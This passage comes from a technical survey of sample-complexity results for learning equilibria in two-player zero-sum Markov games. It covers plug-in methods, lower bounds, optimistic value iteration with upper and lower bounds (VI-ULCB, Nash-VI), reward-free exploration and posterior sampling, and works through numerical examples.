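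| Action pair | Chance of x | Draws of x in 10 | True entry | Estimated entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.450 | 0.425 |
| a1, b2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.275 |
| a2, b1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| a2, b2 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

The true matrix has value 0.422, and the max-player's optimal mix plays a1 with probability 0.813. The estimated matrix has value 0.403, and its optimal mix plays a1 with probability 0.824. In the real game, this second mix guarantees the max-player 0.415, which is 0.007 less than the true value, although one entry of the estimated matrix is off by 0.05. The min-player's mix from the estimated matrix holds the max-player to at most 0.428, so the duality gap of the pair is 0.013.

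Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020) showed in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* that, in the discounted game, an N of order 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) is enough for any ε up to 1/√(1 − γ), for a total of order SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, both up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for the value of the game however the learner carries out step 3, but for the policies it requires an extra condition, explained below.

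For a 12-entry table like the one in the running example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.2 million draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lee's bound for minimax Q-learning exceeds 10¹⁶ updates for the same table.

The number of draws needed per entry grows only logarithmically with the number of states. With a million states and 100,000 draws, at least nine in ten of the estimated probabilities in each row are zero, so the estimated game is a poor approximation of the real one. This does little harm because Shapley's recursion uses each row only to average the next state's value, and 100,000 draws estimate one average well.

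### From an accurate game to a safe policy

When errors are bounded entry by entry, an error of up to d in the matrices can reduce a policy's value by as much as 2H·d. Comparing whole policies avoids that factor of H.

Write V̂(μ, ν) for the expected total reward in the estimated game, and let μ̂ and ν̂ be that game's equilibrium policies. Let μ⋆ be an equilibrium policy of the real game and ν† the min-player's best response to μ̂ in the real game. Then

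V⋆ ≤ V(μ⋆, ν̂) ≈ V̂(μ⋆, ν̂) ≤ V̂(μ̂, ν̂) ≤ V̂(μ̂, ν†) ≈ V(μ̂, ν†)

The first inequality holds because μ⋆ guarantees V⋆ against any opponent. The second holds because μ̂ is a best response to ν̂ in the estimated game, so μ⋆ cannot do better there. The third holds because ν̂ is a best response to μ̂ in the estimated game, so ν† concedes at least as much. The final term is what μ̂ guarantees in the real game. The max-player's shortfall is therefore at most the sum of the two errors marked ≈, each of which is the error in the expected reward of a single pair of policies. The min-player's shortfall has a matching bound.

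### Why the cost grows like H³ per entry

It remains to bound the error in the expected reward of one pair of policies. Let σₕ be the standard deviation of the next state's value, Vₕ₊₁(s′), given the state and actions at step h. An average over N draws is typically off by about σₕ/√N. These errors add up over the episode, so

error ≈ at most (1/√N) · E[σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_H]

A crude bound uses the worst case at every step. Values lie between 0 and H, so σₕ can be of order H, which gives an error of order H²/√N. Reaching an error of ε then requires N of order H⁴/ε².

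That worst case cannot occur at every step of the same episode. Suppose a coin flip at step 1 decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0. Then σ₁ is about H/2, but all the later σₕ are zero because no uncertainty is left. If each reward depends on its own coin flip instead, every σₕ is only 1/2.

The law of total variance makes this exact. The variance of the total reward is the sum of the variances that the successive random events contribute, namely the draws of actions and of next states. The next states contribute σₕ² at each step, and the total reward lies between 0 and H, so

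E[σ₁² + … + σ_H²] ≤ Var(total reward) ≤ H²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the sum of the standard deviations:

E[σ₁ + … + σ_H] ≤ √(H · E[σ₁² + … + σ_H²]) ≤ √(H · H²) = H^(3/2)

The error is therefore of order √(H³/N), so N of order H³/ε² suffices. For H = 100, this is a hundred times fewer draws than the crude bound requires.

Chen and colleagues work out both versions for a fixed policy in a single-player discounted problem. The crude argument gives 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) draws per state, and the refined one gives 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). In the refined version, the σₕ belong to the real game, but the errors add up over the states that play visits in the estimated game, a mismatch that the sketch above skips. When N is very large, play visits similar states in both games. For smaller N, Chen and colleagues treat the mismatch as another value-estimation error, with σ in place of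 the reward, and bound it with the same argument. Repeating this makes the leftover term negligible, provided N is at least of order 1/(1 − γ).

### Whether the planner has to be smooth

The estimate σₕ/√N is valid only if the values being averaged do not depend on the draws. This is a problem for the plug-in method, because the learner computes μ̂ and ν̂ from the same draws.

In an episodic game, the learner avoids the problem by solving the estimated game backward. The values at step h + 1 depend only on the policies from step h + 1 onward, which the learner computed from draws for those steps, so they are independent of the draws for step h.

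In the discounted game, every step uses the same table, so the draws at state s affect the value of s and, through it, the value of every state that can lead back to s. To break this dependence, Zhang and colleagues compare the estimated game with an auxiliary game that the draws at s do not affect. In the auxiliary game, s is an absorbing state, one that play never leaves, with a fixed value.

This comparison works for values, which change little when the game changes little, but policies can change abruptly. If a1 always gives a reward of 1/2 and a2 always gives 1/2 + δ, the optimal policy switches from a1 to a2 as δ goes from negative to positive. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a smooth planner, whose policy in each state changes by at most a constant C times the change in the equilibrium Q-values. A learner can get one by adding a small entropy term to each matrix game, which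 rewards each player for mixing more evenly and makes the solution unique. The number of samples depends on C only through a logarithm, so the entropy term can be very small.

With an arbitrary planner, Zhang and colleagues still get policies by solving one more matrix game in each state, using the estimated Q-values. This loses a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in accuracy, for the reason given in the first section, so the number of samples rises to SAB/((1 − γ)⁵ε²). At γ = 0.99, this is 10,000 times as many samples as a smooth planner needs.

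The episodic version in the 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues has no smoothness condition, so episodic games don't need the smoothing step. Any equilibrium of the estimated game works, and H⁴SAB/ε² samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor, for every ε up to √H.

A learner can also avoid it in a discounted game by turning the game into an episodic one, cut off after roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps times a logarithmic factor, by which point the remaining rewards are negligible. Drawing fresh samples for each step brings the total to SAB/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). This is a factor of 1/(1 − γ) more than smoothing needs, and the resulting policy depends on the step number.

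### Turn-based games

If only one player has a choice in each state, the table has SA rows, where A is the number of actions available to whoever moves. In *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019) find ε-optimal strategies for such games with SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, for any ε below 1. This matches the best possible result for a single player. Their method stores on the order of SA numbers without building a model of the game, and its running time is proportional to the number of samples.

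The method is a form of value iteration, which repeatedly applies Shapley's operation to a table of state values. It needs about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, and drawing a large fresh batch of samples in each round would add another factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the total. Sidford and colleagues avoid this with variance reduction. They use most of the samples once, to estimate the average next value accurately for the starting table v⁰. In later rounds they estimate only the average of the change vⁱ − v⁰, which takes few samples because the change is small. Each run of the procedure halves the error, and its output is the starting table for the next run.

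The method also shifts its estimates so that they err on one side, upward for the min-player. The table starts at the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), and the method adds a margin for sampling error to every later estimate. With high probability, the table then decreases from round to round and stays above the worst-case value of the min-player's current strategy. Once the table is within ε of the true value, that worst-case value is too, so the method loses no accuracy in going from values to policies. A mirror-image run that starts from the smallest possible value gives the max-player's strategy.

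The difficult part of the proof is the horizon factor. In a single-player problem, the estimate for the greedy action is at least as large as the estimate for the optimal action, so we can add up the errors along the optimal policy, where the law of total variance applies. In a game, this inequality reverses in the states where the opponent moves. Sidford and colleagues instead construct a strategy used only in the proof. It changes from step to step, and its value never exceeds the true value of the game. They add up the errors along this strategy and prove a total-variance bound for it.

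### The lower bound

The proof that no method can do much better uses games that are hard to tell apart but require different policies. In these games, a player earns 1 at every step until play drops into a dead state, where all later rewards are 0. Most actions cause a drop with probability 1/H. In each state and step, one of the A actions has a drop probability lower by a small amount α, and the learner has to find that action.

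A player who never finds the better actions has about H·α more drops per episode, and each drop reduces the reward by up to H. The loss is of order H²α, so it reaches ε when α is about ε/H².

N draws for one action produce about N/H drops, give or take √(N/H). The better action produces N·α fewer on average. This difference is detectable only if N·α is at least √(N/H), so N must be of order 1/(Hα²) = H³/ε². With H = 100 and ε = 1, the learner has to distinguish a drop probability of 1% from one of 0.99%, which takes about a million draws.

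The player loses value of order H in a drop, which has probability 1/H, so σₕ² is about H at every step where the player is still earning. By the total-variance argument, this is the largest variance that can persist through a whole episode, which is why the game is so hard.

Draws for one action, state or step give no information about any other, so the learner must repeat the test for all S·A·H combinations, which takes on the order of H⁴SA/ε² samples in total. Missing the better action at a single step lowers the learner's value by only about ε/H, but a learner with far fewer samples would miss it at most of the steps, and the losses would add up to order ε.

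Chen and colleagues make the argument rigorous for the discounted single-player problem. They build one candidate problem for each possible location of a better action, plus one with no change, and show that the candidates generate almost the same data. Fano's lemma, a result from information theory, then implies that any rule for guessing the true candidate from the data fails at least a quarter of the time on some candidate. A method that always found an ε-optimal deterministic policy would give a better rule, because only the true candidate's optimal policy is within ε of optimal. Any such method therefore needs at least a constant times SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples.

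Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, extend the episodic bound to games by a reduction. If A is at least B, they take the hard single-player problem and add a min-player whose B actions all have the same effect, so finding an equilibrium requires solving the original single-player problem. If B is larger, they swap the players' roles. No method can therefore find an ε-approximate equilibrium of every game using fewer than order H⁴S·max(A, B)/ε² samples, for any ε up to a small constant fraction of H.

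The bound is often written with A + B instead of max(A, B), because max(A, B) is always between half of A + B and A + B. The plug-in method needs about min(A, B) times as many samples as the bound, which is about ten times as many when both players have ten actions. Q-FTRL, described in a later section, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Learners without a simulator

The same bound applies to self-play, because a learner can use a simulator to imitate ordinary play by starting at s₁, choosing actions and requesting the next state for H steps. Any self-play method that succeeds with T samples would therefore succeed with T simulator calls. Self-play requires a good policy only from the fixed start state, so the hard game also needs a start state that leads to each of the others with equal probability. A policy that is good from there has to be good in most states.

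Each episode yields H samples, so the lower bound for self-play is H³S(A + B)/ε² episodes. Liu and colleagues credit this bound to Jin and colleagues (2018) and Domingues and colleagues (2020).

The lower bound above also implies a lower bound on regret. A policy pair drawn at random from the K pairs played has an expected duality gap equal to the Nash regret divided by K. By that bound, some game makes the gap exceed ε with probability at least 1/4, where ε is of order √(H³S(A + B)/K), so the expected gap is at least ε/4. The Nash regret is therefore at least of order √(H³S(A + B)K), which equals √(H²S(A + B)T) because T = KH. This holds once K is at least of order HS(A + B), so that ε is in the range the original bound covers.

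### When the rewards come after the data

The plug-in method samples without using the rewards. In the single-player problem, this requires no extra samples because uniform sampling is optimal, but in games it makes a difference. Zhang and colleagues call a learner reward-agnostic if it collects all its data before it sees the reward function, as can happen when a designer keeps revising the rewards. They prove that such a learner needs on the order of SAB/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. For a learner that knows the rewards while sampling, their lower bound is only S(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²).

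Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an adversary might choose the rewards. For example, suppose that each state of the hard game has A rows and B columns, and that one row in each column has a slightly lower drop probability. After the learner finishes sampling, an adversary picks a column and reveals rewards that give the max-player a bonus in all columns except that one. The min-player will then always choose the column without the bonus. To find the best row there, the max-player needs accurate estimates of all A entries in the column. The learner cannot know in advance which column the adversary will pick, so it needs accurate estimates of all A·B entries. A learner that saw the rewards first would sample only the column without the bonus. With B = 1 there is only one column, so the difference disappears.

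The plug-in method is therefore optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for a reward-agnostic learner. It can also reuse its data across reward functions, so handling M of them takes only about log M times as many samples as handling one. VI-Zero, by Liu and colleagues, is a counterpart for learners without a simulator. It explores the game with all rewards set to zero, then finds ε-approximate equilibria for M reward functions in H⁴SAB·log M/ε² episodes. The factor AB is unavoidable here too, because a learner with a simulator could generate the same episodes.

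When the learner does know the rewards, uniform sampling wastes draws on action pairs that matter little to the equilibrium. In the running example, equilibrium play at step 1 chooses (a2, b2) in only one episode in sixteen, but the plug-in method gives that pair a quarter of its step 1 draws. The learner cannot skip such pairs from the start, because it finds out which ones matter only as it solves the game. To reduce the factor of AB in the number of samples to A + B, it must adapt its sampling as the two players' policies change.

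## Model-based self-play with upper and lower value estimates

Without a simulator, the learner only gets data on the states and action pairs reached by the policies it plays. Like the plug-in method, the methods in this section plan in an estimated game, but they solve it again before every episode and shift the estimates so that the resulting policies visit the parts of the game where data are scarce.

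### Why one optimistic table is not enough

For a single player, optimism is enough to drive exploration. The learner adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, large enough that the estimate almost certainly exceeds the action's true value, and plays the action with the highest estimate. If that action is as good as its estimate, the learner loses nothing by playing it, and if it is worse, the new data shrinks the bonus and lowers the estimate.

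In a game, a table that errs upwards is optimistic for the max-player and pessimistic for the min-player. Take state x of the running example, and suppose that the players have tried both rows against b1 but have never tried b2. An algorithm that starts every entry at the largest possible total, H = 2, then has this table, ignoring the small bonuses on the entries it has tried:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
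| a1 | 1 | 2 |
| a2 | 0 | 2 |

Column b1 has the lower estimated payoff whatever the max-player does, so the min-player chooses it, and the max-player's best response is a1. The players settle on (a1, b1) and never try b2. The table gives x a value of 1, when its true value is 1/2, and (a1, b1) has a duality gap of 1, the largest possible in that state.

The min-player needs estimates that err on the low side. If the untried cells contain 0, b2 looks attractive and the min-player tries it. The learner therefore keeps an upper table Q⁺ and a lower table Q⁻, and the gap between them measures its remaining uncertainty about each entry.

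The Nash regret depends on what an opponent could win against the policies played, so the two tables have to bound more than the value of the game. Q⁺ has to lie above what a best response earns against the min-player's current policy ν, and Q⁻ below what the max-player's current policy μ guarantees. If the tables bounded only the equilibrium value, they could meet at V⋆ while ν remained easy to exploit.

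How to choose μ and ν from two tables is less obvious. Having each player act greedily on its own table does not fully specify the policies, because the best row depends on the column the other player chooses. Each player could instead solve its own table as a zero-sum game, but Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* that the resulting upper value is not a valid bound.

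A one-step game shows how solving Q⁺ and Q⁻ separately can fail. The learner knows that the max-player's payoff for a1 is 0.5 against b1 and 0.4 against b2, and that the payoff for a2 against b1 is 0. It has not tried (a2, b2), whose true payoff is 1, so that entry is 1 in Q⁺ and 0 in Q⁻. If the max-player solves Q⁺ alone, it plays a1 with probability 10/11. If the min-player solves Q⁻ alone, it plays b2, because a1 is the better row in Q⁻ and b2 gives the lower payoff against a1. The expected value of Q⁺ under these two strategies is 5/11, or about 0.45, but a max-player who answers b2 with a2 earns 1, which is more than this upper estimate.

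### VI-ULCB

Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, choose the two policies jointly. At each state, μ and ν form a Nash equilibrium of a game in which μ is a best reply to ν under the payoffs Q⁺ and ν is a best reply to μ under the payoffs Q⁻. In the one-step game above, (a2, b2) is such an equilibrium because a2 is the best reply to b2 in Q⁺, and both entries in row a2 of Q⁻ are 0. The upper value is then 1, a correct bound, and the players try the missing pair.

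VI-ULCB (value iteration with upper and lower confidence bounds) works backwards through the steps before each episode. For an entry with t visits, it adds a bonus of order H·√(S/t) to the estimate of Q⁺ and subtracts it from the estimate of Q⁻. It then finds the equilibrium at each state, averages both tables under it to get an upper and a lower state value, and uses these to update the previous step. After step 1, the players play one episode with the new policies.

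Bai and Jin prove that the Nash regret of VI-ULCB is of order √(H³S²ABT), up to logarithmic factors, and that Õ(H⁴S²AB/ε²) episodes suffice to find a policy pair with an expected duality gap of at most ε. Earlier results of this kind needed either a simulator or, in Wei and colleagues (2017), the assumption that each player can reach every state whatever the other does, whereas VI-ULCB needs neither.

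Separate payoff tables make an equilibrium hard to compute. A linear program can solve a zero-sum matrix game because whatever one player guarantees limits the other. With separate tables, the max-player's gain no longer equals the min-player's loss, so the game is general-sum, and finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them, and theorists conjecture that none exists. In practice the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually finds an equilibrium quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

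Turn-based games avoid this problem because only one player chooses at each state. If the max-player chooses, the equilibrium is the row with the largest entry in Q⁺, and if the min-player chooses, it is the column with the smallest entry in Q⁻. VI-ULCB therefore runs in polynomial time, and its regret falls to order √(H³S²(A + B)T) because each step's table has at most max(A, B) entries per state.

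For simultaneous moves, Bai and Jin also give a polynomial-time method, VI-Explore, which explores first and plans afterward. For each state, it sets an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 elsewhere, and treats each pair of actions as one action of a single player. An ordinary single-player algorithm learns to reach the state as often as possible, and the learner then replays that policy to collect transitions there. VI-Explore uses these transitions to estimate the game and solve it. Because it keeps one value table instead of separate upper and lower ones, the game at each state is zero-sum and can be solved by linear programming.

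VI-Explore needs on the order of H⁵S²AB/ε² + H⁷S⁴AB/ε episodes. It ignores the reward while exploring, so each of those episodes can add up to H to the regret. Exploring longer improves the final policy but adds more regret, and the best choice of exploration length gives regret that grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Xie and colleagues found that the learner does not need a Nash equilibrium of the two-table game. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is enough, and it is easy to compute. A CCE is a joint distribution π over action pairs that satisfies two inequalities:

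Σ π(a, b)·Q⁺(a, b) ≥ Σ π(a, b)·Q⁺(a′, b) for every row a′

Σ π(a, b)·Q⁻(a, b) ≤ Σ π(a, b)·Q⁻(a, b′) for every column b′

The sums run over all pairs (a, b). If a device draws a pair from π and shows each player their own action, neither player can do better by committing in advance to one fixed action while the other plays the action shown.

Finding a CCE means solving a linear program. The unknowns are the A·B probabilities π(a, b), which must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the two lines above add A + B linear constraints. A solution always exists, because every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE.

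The players' actions can be correlated, which matters when the players have a common interest in exploring. Suppose that (a1, b1) and (a2, b2) are untried, with value 1 in Q⁺ and 0 in Q⁻, and that the other two pairs are known to give a reward of 1/2. Both players then want to match, the max-player because a match might give a reward of 1 and the min-player because it might give 0. One CCE tosses a fair coin to choose between (a1, b1) and (a2, b2). This is an equilibrium because a player who instead commits to a fixed action matches only half the time. Independent mixing cannot produce this distribution, but in self-play one procedure controls both players, so it can draw the pair itself.

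A Nash equilibrium requires independent policies, so the learner takes the marginals of π. The max-player's policy μ gives each row its total probability under π, and the min-player's policy ν does the same for columns. Let V⁺ be the average of Q⁺ under π. The right side of the first inequality depends on π only through ν, so V⁺ is at least the Q⁺ payoff of every row against ν. If Q⁺ is an upper bound on what a best response to the min-player can earn after each pair of actions, then V⁺ is an upper bound on what it can earn from this state. By the same argument, V⁻, the average of Q⁻ under π, is a lower bound on what μ guarantees. The duality gap of the marginals is therefore at most V⁺ − V⁻, which the learner can compute without knowing the true game.

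If the two tables are identical, the gap is zero and the marginals are an exact Nash equilibrium. Xie and colleagues warn that a tiny change to the tables can move the CCE value by 1 or more. This complicates their proof for games too large for a table, but not the tabular case.

### Nash-VI line by line

Optimistic Nash value iteration, or Nash-VI, combines the CCE step with smaller bonuses. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, every entry of Q⁺ starts at H, every entry of Q⁻ starts at 0, and all visit counts start at 0. Each episode then goes as follows:

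1. Start at the last step and work backwards. For every state and pair of actions with t > 0 visits, let P̂ be the observed frequencies of the next states.
2. Compute the bonus β, which accounts for sampling error. It is c·(√(H²ι/t) + H²Sι/t) in the simpler version, where c is a constant and ι a logarithmic factor.
3. Compute the auxiliary bonus γ = (c/H)·Σ P̂(s′)·(V⁺(s′) − V⁻(s′)), which is a small multiple of the expected gap at the next step.
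4. Set Q⁺ to the reward plus the average of V⁺(s′) under P̂, plus β + γ, capped at H. Set Q⁻ to the reward plus the average of V⁻(s′), minus β + γ, and no lower than 0.
5. At each state, find a CCE π of the two tables, and set V⁺(s) and V⁻(s) to the averages of Q⁺ and Q⁻ under π.
6. At the start state, compare V⁺ − V⁻ with the smallest value seen so far. If it is smaller, save the current π.
7. Play one episode by drawing pairs of actions from π, and update the counts.

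After the last episode, the algorithm outputs the marginals of the saved π, which are a single pair of Markov policies.

Saving the policy pair from the episode with the smallest gap gives a better guarantee than drawing one of the K pairs at random. The smallest of the K gaps is at most their average, so the regret bound divided by K applies directly to the saved pair, without the loss from applying Markov's inequality to a random draw.

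### A planning pass by hand

Suppose the players have played the running example 20 times. At step 1 they have chosen (a1, b1) 12 times, (a1, b2) 3 times, (a2, b1) once and (a2, b2) 4 times. They have therefore been in x 16 times and in y 4 times. Suppose also that they chose each of the four action pairs equally often in each of these states.

At these counts the theoretical bonus exceeds the payoff range, so the illustration uses β = 0.2/√t and c/H = 0.1. It also caps each upper entry at the reward still available, which is 1 at step 2 and 2 at step 1. The bounds remain valid because the example's transitions are deterministic, so the estimated probabilities are exact.

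At step 2 no reward follows, so γ = 0. Each bracket in the table holds one row of the matrix:

| State | Visits per pair | Q⁺ | Q⁻ | V⁺ | V⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) | (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| y | 1 | (1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.533) | (0.8, 0), (0, 0.133) | 0.435 | 0.114 |

In both states the CCE is unique and is also a Nash equilibrium, so we can find it without a linear program by choosing each player's probabilities to make the other player indifferent. In y, for example, the min-player chooses b1 with probability 0.294, which gives the two rows of Q⁺ the same expected value. The max-player chooses a1 with probability 0.143, which does the same for the two columns of Q⁻.

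Now the pass moves back to step 1. Each entry adds the immediate reward, the value of the next state and the two bonuses:

| Action pair | Visits | β | γ | Q⁺ | Q⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 12 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| a1, b2 | 3 | 0.115 | 0.032 | 0.583 | 0 |
| a2, b1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.032 | 0.667 | 0 |
| a2, b2 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 1.160 | 0.840 |

Row a2 has the higher upper value in both columns, so the max-player plays a2. Against a2, column b1 has the smaller lower value, so the min-player plays b1. The CCE therefore puts all its weight on (a2, b1). The players have tried this pair only once, and it leads to the state they know least about. The upper and lower values of the start state are 0.667 and 0, which bounds the duality gap of these policies by 0.667. The true gap is 0.357.

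In episode 21 the players choose (a2, b1) and reach y. Suppose they draw (a2, b2) there, the most likely pair. Both entries now have two visits, and the next pass gives upper and lower values of 0.613 and 0.266 at the start state. This one episode has reduced the certified gap from 0.667 to 0.347. At step 1 the max-player now plays a1 with probability 0.70 and the min-player plays b1 with probability 0.93. The true duality gap of the new policies is 0.076, so they are much closer to equilibrium than the certified gap guarantees.

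### How the two bonuses save a factor of HS

VI-ULCB and Nash-VI differ mainly in the size of their bonuses. The bonus must cover the error from averaging next-state values with P̂ instead of the true probabilities P. Here the next-state value is G(s′), the most that any max-player can earn against the current ν from s′ onwards.

Because ν comes from the same data as P̂, G could be a function for which P̂ is unusually wrong. VI-ULCB therefore uses a bonus large enough to cover the error for every possible G at once. This raises the bonus from order H/√t, which would be enough if G were fixed, to H·√(S/t), and multiplies the number of visits needed by S.

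Nash-VI splits G into V⋆ and the remainder G − V⋆. The equilibrium value V⋆ does not depend on the data, so a bonus of order H/√t covers it. The remainder does depend on the data, but it is at most V⁺ − V⁻, which shrinks as the learner improves. The estimated probability of each next state is off by at most about √(P̂(s′)/t) + 1/t, and

√(P̂(s′)/t) ≤ P̂(s′)/H + H/t

Multiplying by the remainder, which is at most H, and summing over the S next states gives two terms. The first is 1/H times the expected gap at the next step, which γ covers, and the second is of order H²S/t. The factor S has moved from the 1/√t part of the bonus to a part that falls like 1/t, so its effect is negligible once t is large.

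Adding γ increases the gap by a factor of at most about 1 + c′/H at each step, for some constant c′. Over H steps this compounds to at most about (1 + c′/H)^H, which is below e^c′ for any H.

The remaining factor of H comes from the other part of β. The simpler bonus assumes that next-state values always vary by as much as H. The Bernstein bonus, derived from Bernstein's inequality, replaces H² with an estimate of the actual variance. Nash-VI computes this estimate under P̂ from the midpoint of V⁺ and V⁻. By the law of total variance, as in the simulator analysis, these variances sum to at most about H² over an episode instead of H³.

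### The guarantee

With the Bernstein bonus, Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability Nash-VI outputs an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after a number of episodes of order

H³SAB/ε² + H³S²AB/ε

up to logarithmic factors. Its Nash regret is of order √(H²SABT) + H³S²AB. The regret counts the duality gaps of the marginal policies, although the players actually play the correlated draws.

| Method | Episodes, leading term | Nash regret, leading term | Polynomial time |
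|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | H⁴S²AB/ε² | √(H³S²ABT) | only for turn-based games |
| VI-Explore | H⁵S²AB/ε² | (H⁵S²ABT²)^(1/3) | yes |
| Nash-VI, simple bonus | H⁴SAB/ε² | √(H³SABT) | yes |
| Nash-VI, Bernstein bonus | H³SAB/ε² | √(H²SABT) | yes |
| Lower bound | H³S(A + B)/ε² | √(H²S(A + B)T) | |

The leading term matches the lower bound except for a factor of about min(A, B), but it is the larger term only when ε is below about 1/S. In a game with 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, the second term is a hundred times as large as the first, so the bound grows with S². Even then, the bound is smaller than VI-ULCB's by a factor of H/ε. VI-Explore requires an even smaller ε, below about 1/(H²S²), for the first term of its bound to be the larger one.

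Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods for a single player reach the optimal rate even when data are scarce. The S² term in Nash-VI's bound is therefore not inherent to model-based learning, though the lower bounds above leave open whether it is necessary in games.

Before each episode, Nash-VI also has to solve a linear program with A·B unknowns for every state and step. This takes polynomial time, but it is a lot of computation for a game with many states.

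The technique behind γ requires a zero-sum game because it separates out a single fixed V⋆, whereas a general-sum game can have many equilibria with different values. Liu and colleagues extend the algorithm to general-sum games with any number of players, but neither γ nor the Bernstein bonus applies there, and the bound returns to H⁴S²/ε² times the product of the players' numbers of actions.

### Why the regret bound holds

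The proof has four steps.

Backward induction from the last step, where all values are 0, shows that the bounds are valid. If V⁺ and V⁻ are valid at step h + 1, then Q⁺ and Q⁻ are valid at step h because β + γ covers the estimation error. The CCE inequalities then make V⁺ and V⁻ valid at step h. With high probability, the bounds are valid in every episode at once, so the duality gap in each episode is at most V⁺(s₁) − V⁻(s₁).

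By construction, the gap Q⁺ − Q⁻ at a pair of actions is at most 2β + 2γ plus the expected gap at the next state. Since γ is a small fraction of that expected gap, the gap at step h is at most 2β plus (1 + c′/H) times the gap at step h + 1, apart from random fluctuations. Applying this bound at each step of the episode shows that the gap at the start is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses along the path the players take, plus the fluctuations. The fluctuations have mean zero and add only order √(H²T) over all episodes.

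**Bonuses shrink with visits.** The simple bonus is of order H/√n + H²S/n on the nth visit to an entry. Because the players follow π, every large bonus that widens the gap between the upper and lower values belongs to an entry they are likely to visit, and visiting that entry reduces its bonus.

The T visits are spread over H·S·A·B entries. If one entry receives N visits, the sum of 1/√n over those visits is at most 2√N. The total over all entries is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so it is at most 2√(HSAB·T). Multiplying by H gives regret of order √(H³SABT) with the simple bonus. The H²S/n terms add up to only H²S·HSAB = H³S²AB times a logarithm, because the sum of 1/n grows logarithmically.

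For the Bernstein bonus, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of σ/√n by the square root of (the sum of σ²) times (the sum of 1/n). The variances add up to about H² per episode, or H·T in total, and the sum of 1/n is at most HSAB times a logarithm. Up to the logarithm, their product is H²SABT, and its square root gives the regret in the theorem.

### Exploring with no reward at all

VI-Zero, the reward-free counterpart of the plug-in method, explores with a single table. Each entry omits the reward and is the bonus β plus the average next value under P̂, capped at H. At each state the learner picks the pair of actions with the largest entry, so both players cooperate to go where the uncertainty is greatest. The algorithm keeps the estimated model from the episode in which the start state had the smallest value.

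One table is enough because it bounds how far the estimated game can be from the real one, rather than estimating a payoff. The bound holds for any reward function the learner fixed independently of the data. Liu and colleagues show that an equilibrium of the estimated game has a duality gap in the real game of at most eight times the table's entry for the start state. Planning can use any method for solving a known zero-sum game, including Shapley recursion.

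VI-Explore divides the work in the same way, but VI-Zero does not target one state at a time, which saves a factor of H·S in the leading term. VI-Zero needs a factor of H more episodes than Nash-VI because it cannot estimate the variance of values whose rewards it has not seen. It also has no regret guarantee, because its exploration policies ignore the reward. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of H²SAB/ε² episodes for reward-free learning, which leaves a gap of H² between the upper and lower bounds.

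### Sampling a game instead of adding bonuses

Posterior sampling explores by randomly sampling games instead of adding bonuses. In Yueh, Zhao and colleagues' *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026), each player keeps a probability distribution over possible games and updates it by Bayes' rule after every episode. Before each episode, each player independently draws a game from that distribution and plays its own equilibrium strategy for that game. Where data are scarce, the sampled games vary widely, so the players try different strategies. Each sampled game is zero-sum, so the players need neither a CCE nor shared randomness.

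The proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the true game and the game that the max-player draws have the same distribution, so their expected values are equal. The max-player's expected loss in an episode therefore equals the expected difference between the drawn game's value and the actual payoff. In the drawn game, the equilibrium opponent is the worst possible one for μ, so μ earns at least as much there against the actual opponent. The expected loss is then at most the expected difference between the payoffs of the same policy pair in the two games, which shrinks as the data accumulate.

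When both players use the method, the absolute value of the expected regret after K episodes is at most 37·HS·√(ABKH·log(SABKH)). Yueh and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1, which gives a trivial limit of 2KH. For a game the size of the running example, the bound drops below that limit only after about 400,000 episodes.

This regret is weaker than the Nash regret. It compares what the players earn with the value of the game, so it can be negative, and one player's mistakes can cancel the other's. In the running example, uniform play earns the max-player 5/48 more than the value, yet its duality gap is 5/12. A small value of this regret therefore does not show that either policy is safe, and it gives no sample complexity for finding an equilibrium. However, the upper bound for one player still holds when the opponent follows any other learning rule.

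The guarantee is also an average over games drawn from the prior, so it does not bound the regret in any one fixed game. *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) noted that no earlier posterior sampling method for stochastic games had a guarantee for a fixed game. The closest result, from 2021, was also an average over a prior and applied to games that never end. Yueh and colleagues tested their method on a grid where a predator chases its prey. They found that regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes and that the method compared well with fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's past behaviour.

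### Optimism without a bonus

Bonuses are easy to compute for a table, because visit counts say how uncertain each entry is. For a model such as a neural network, nobody has an equally reliable count. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, put the optimism into the fitting of the model instead. Each round of their algorithm, VMG, has four stages:

1. Compute an equilibrium of the current model.
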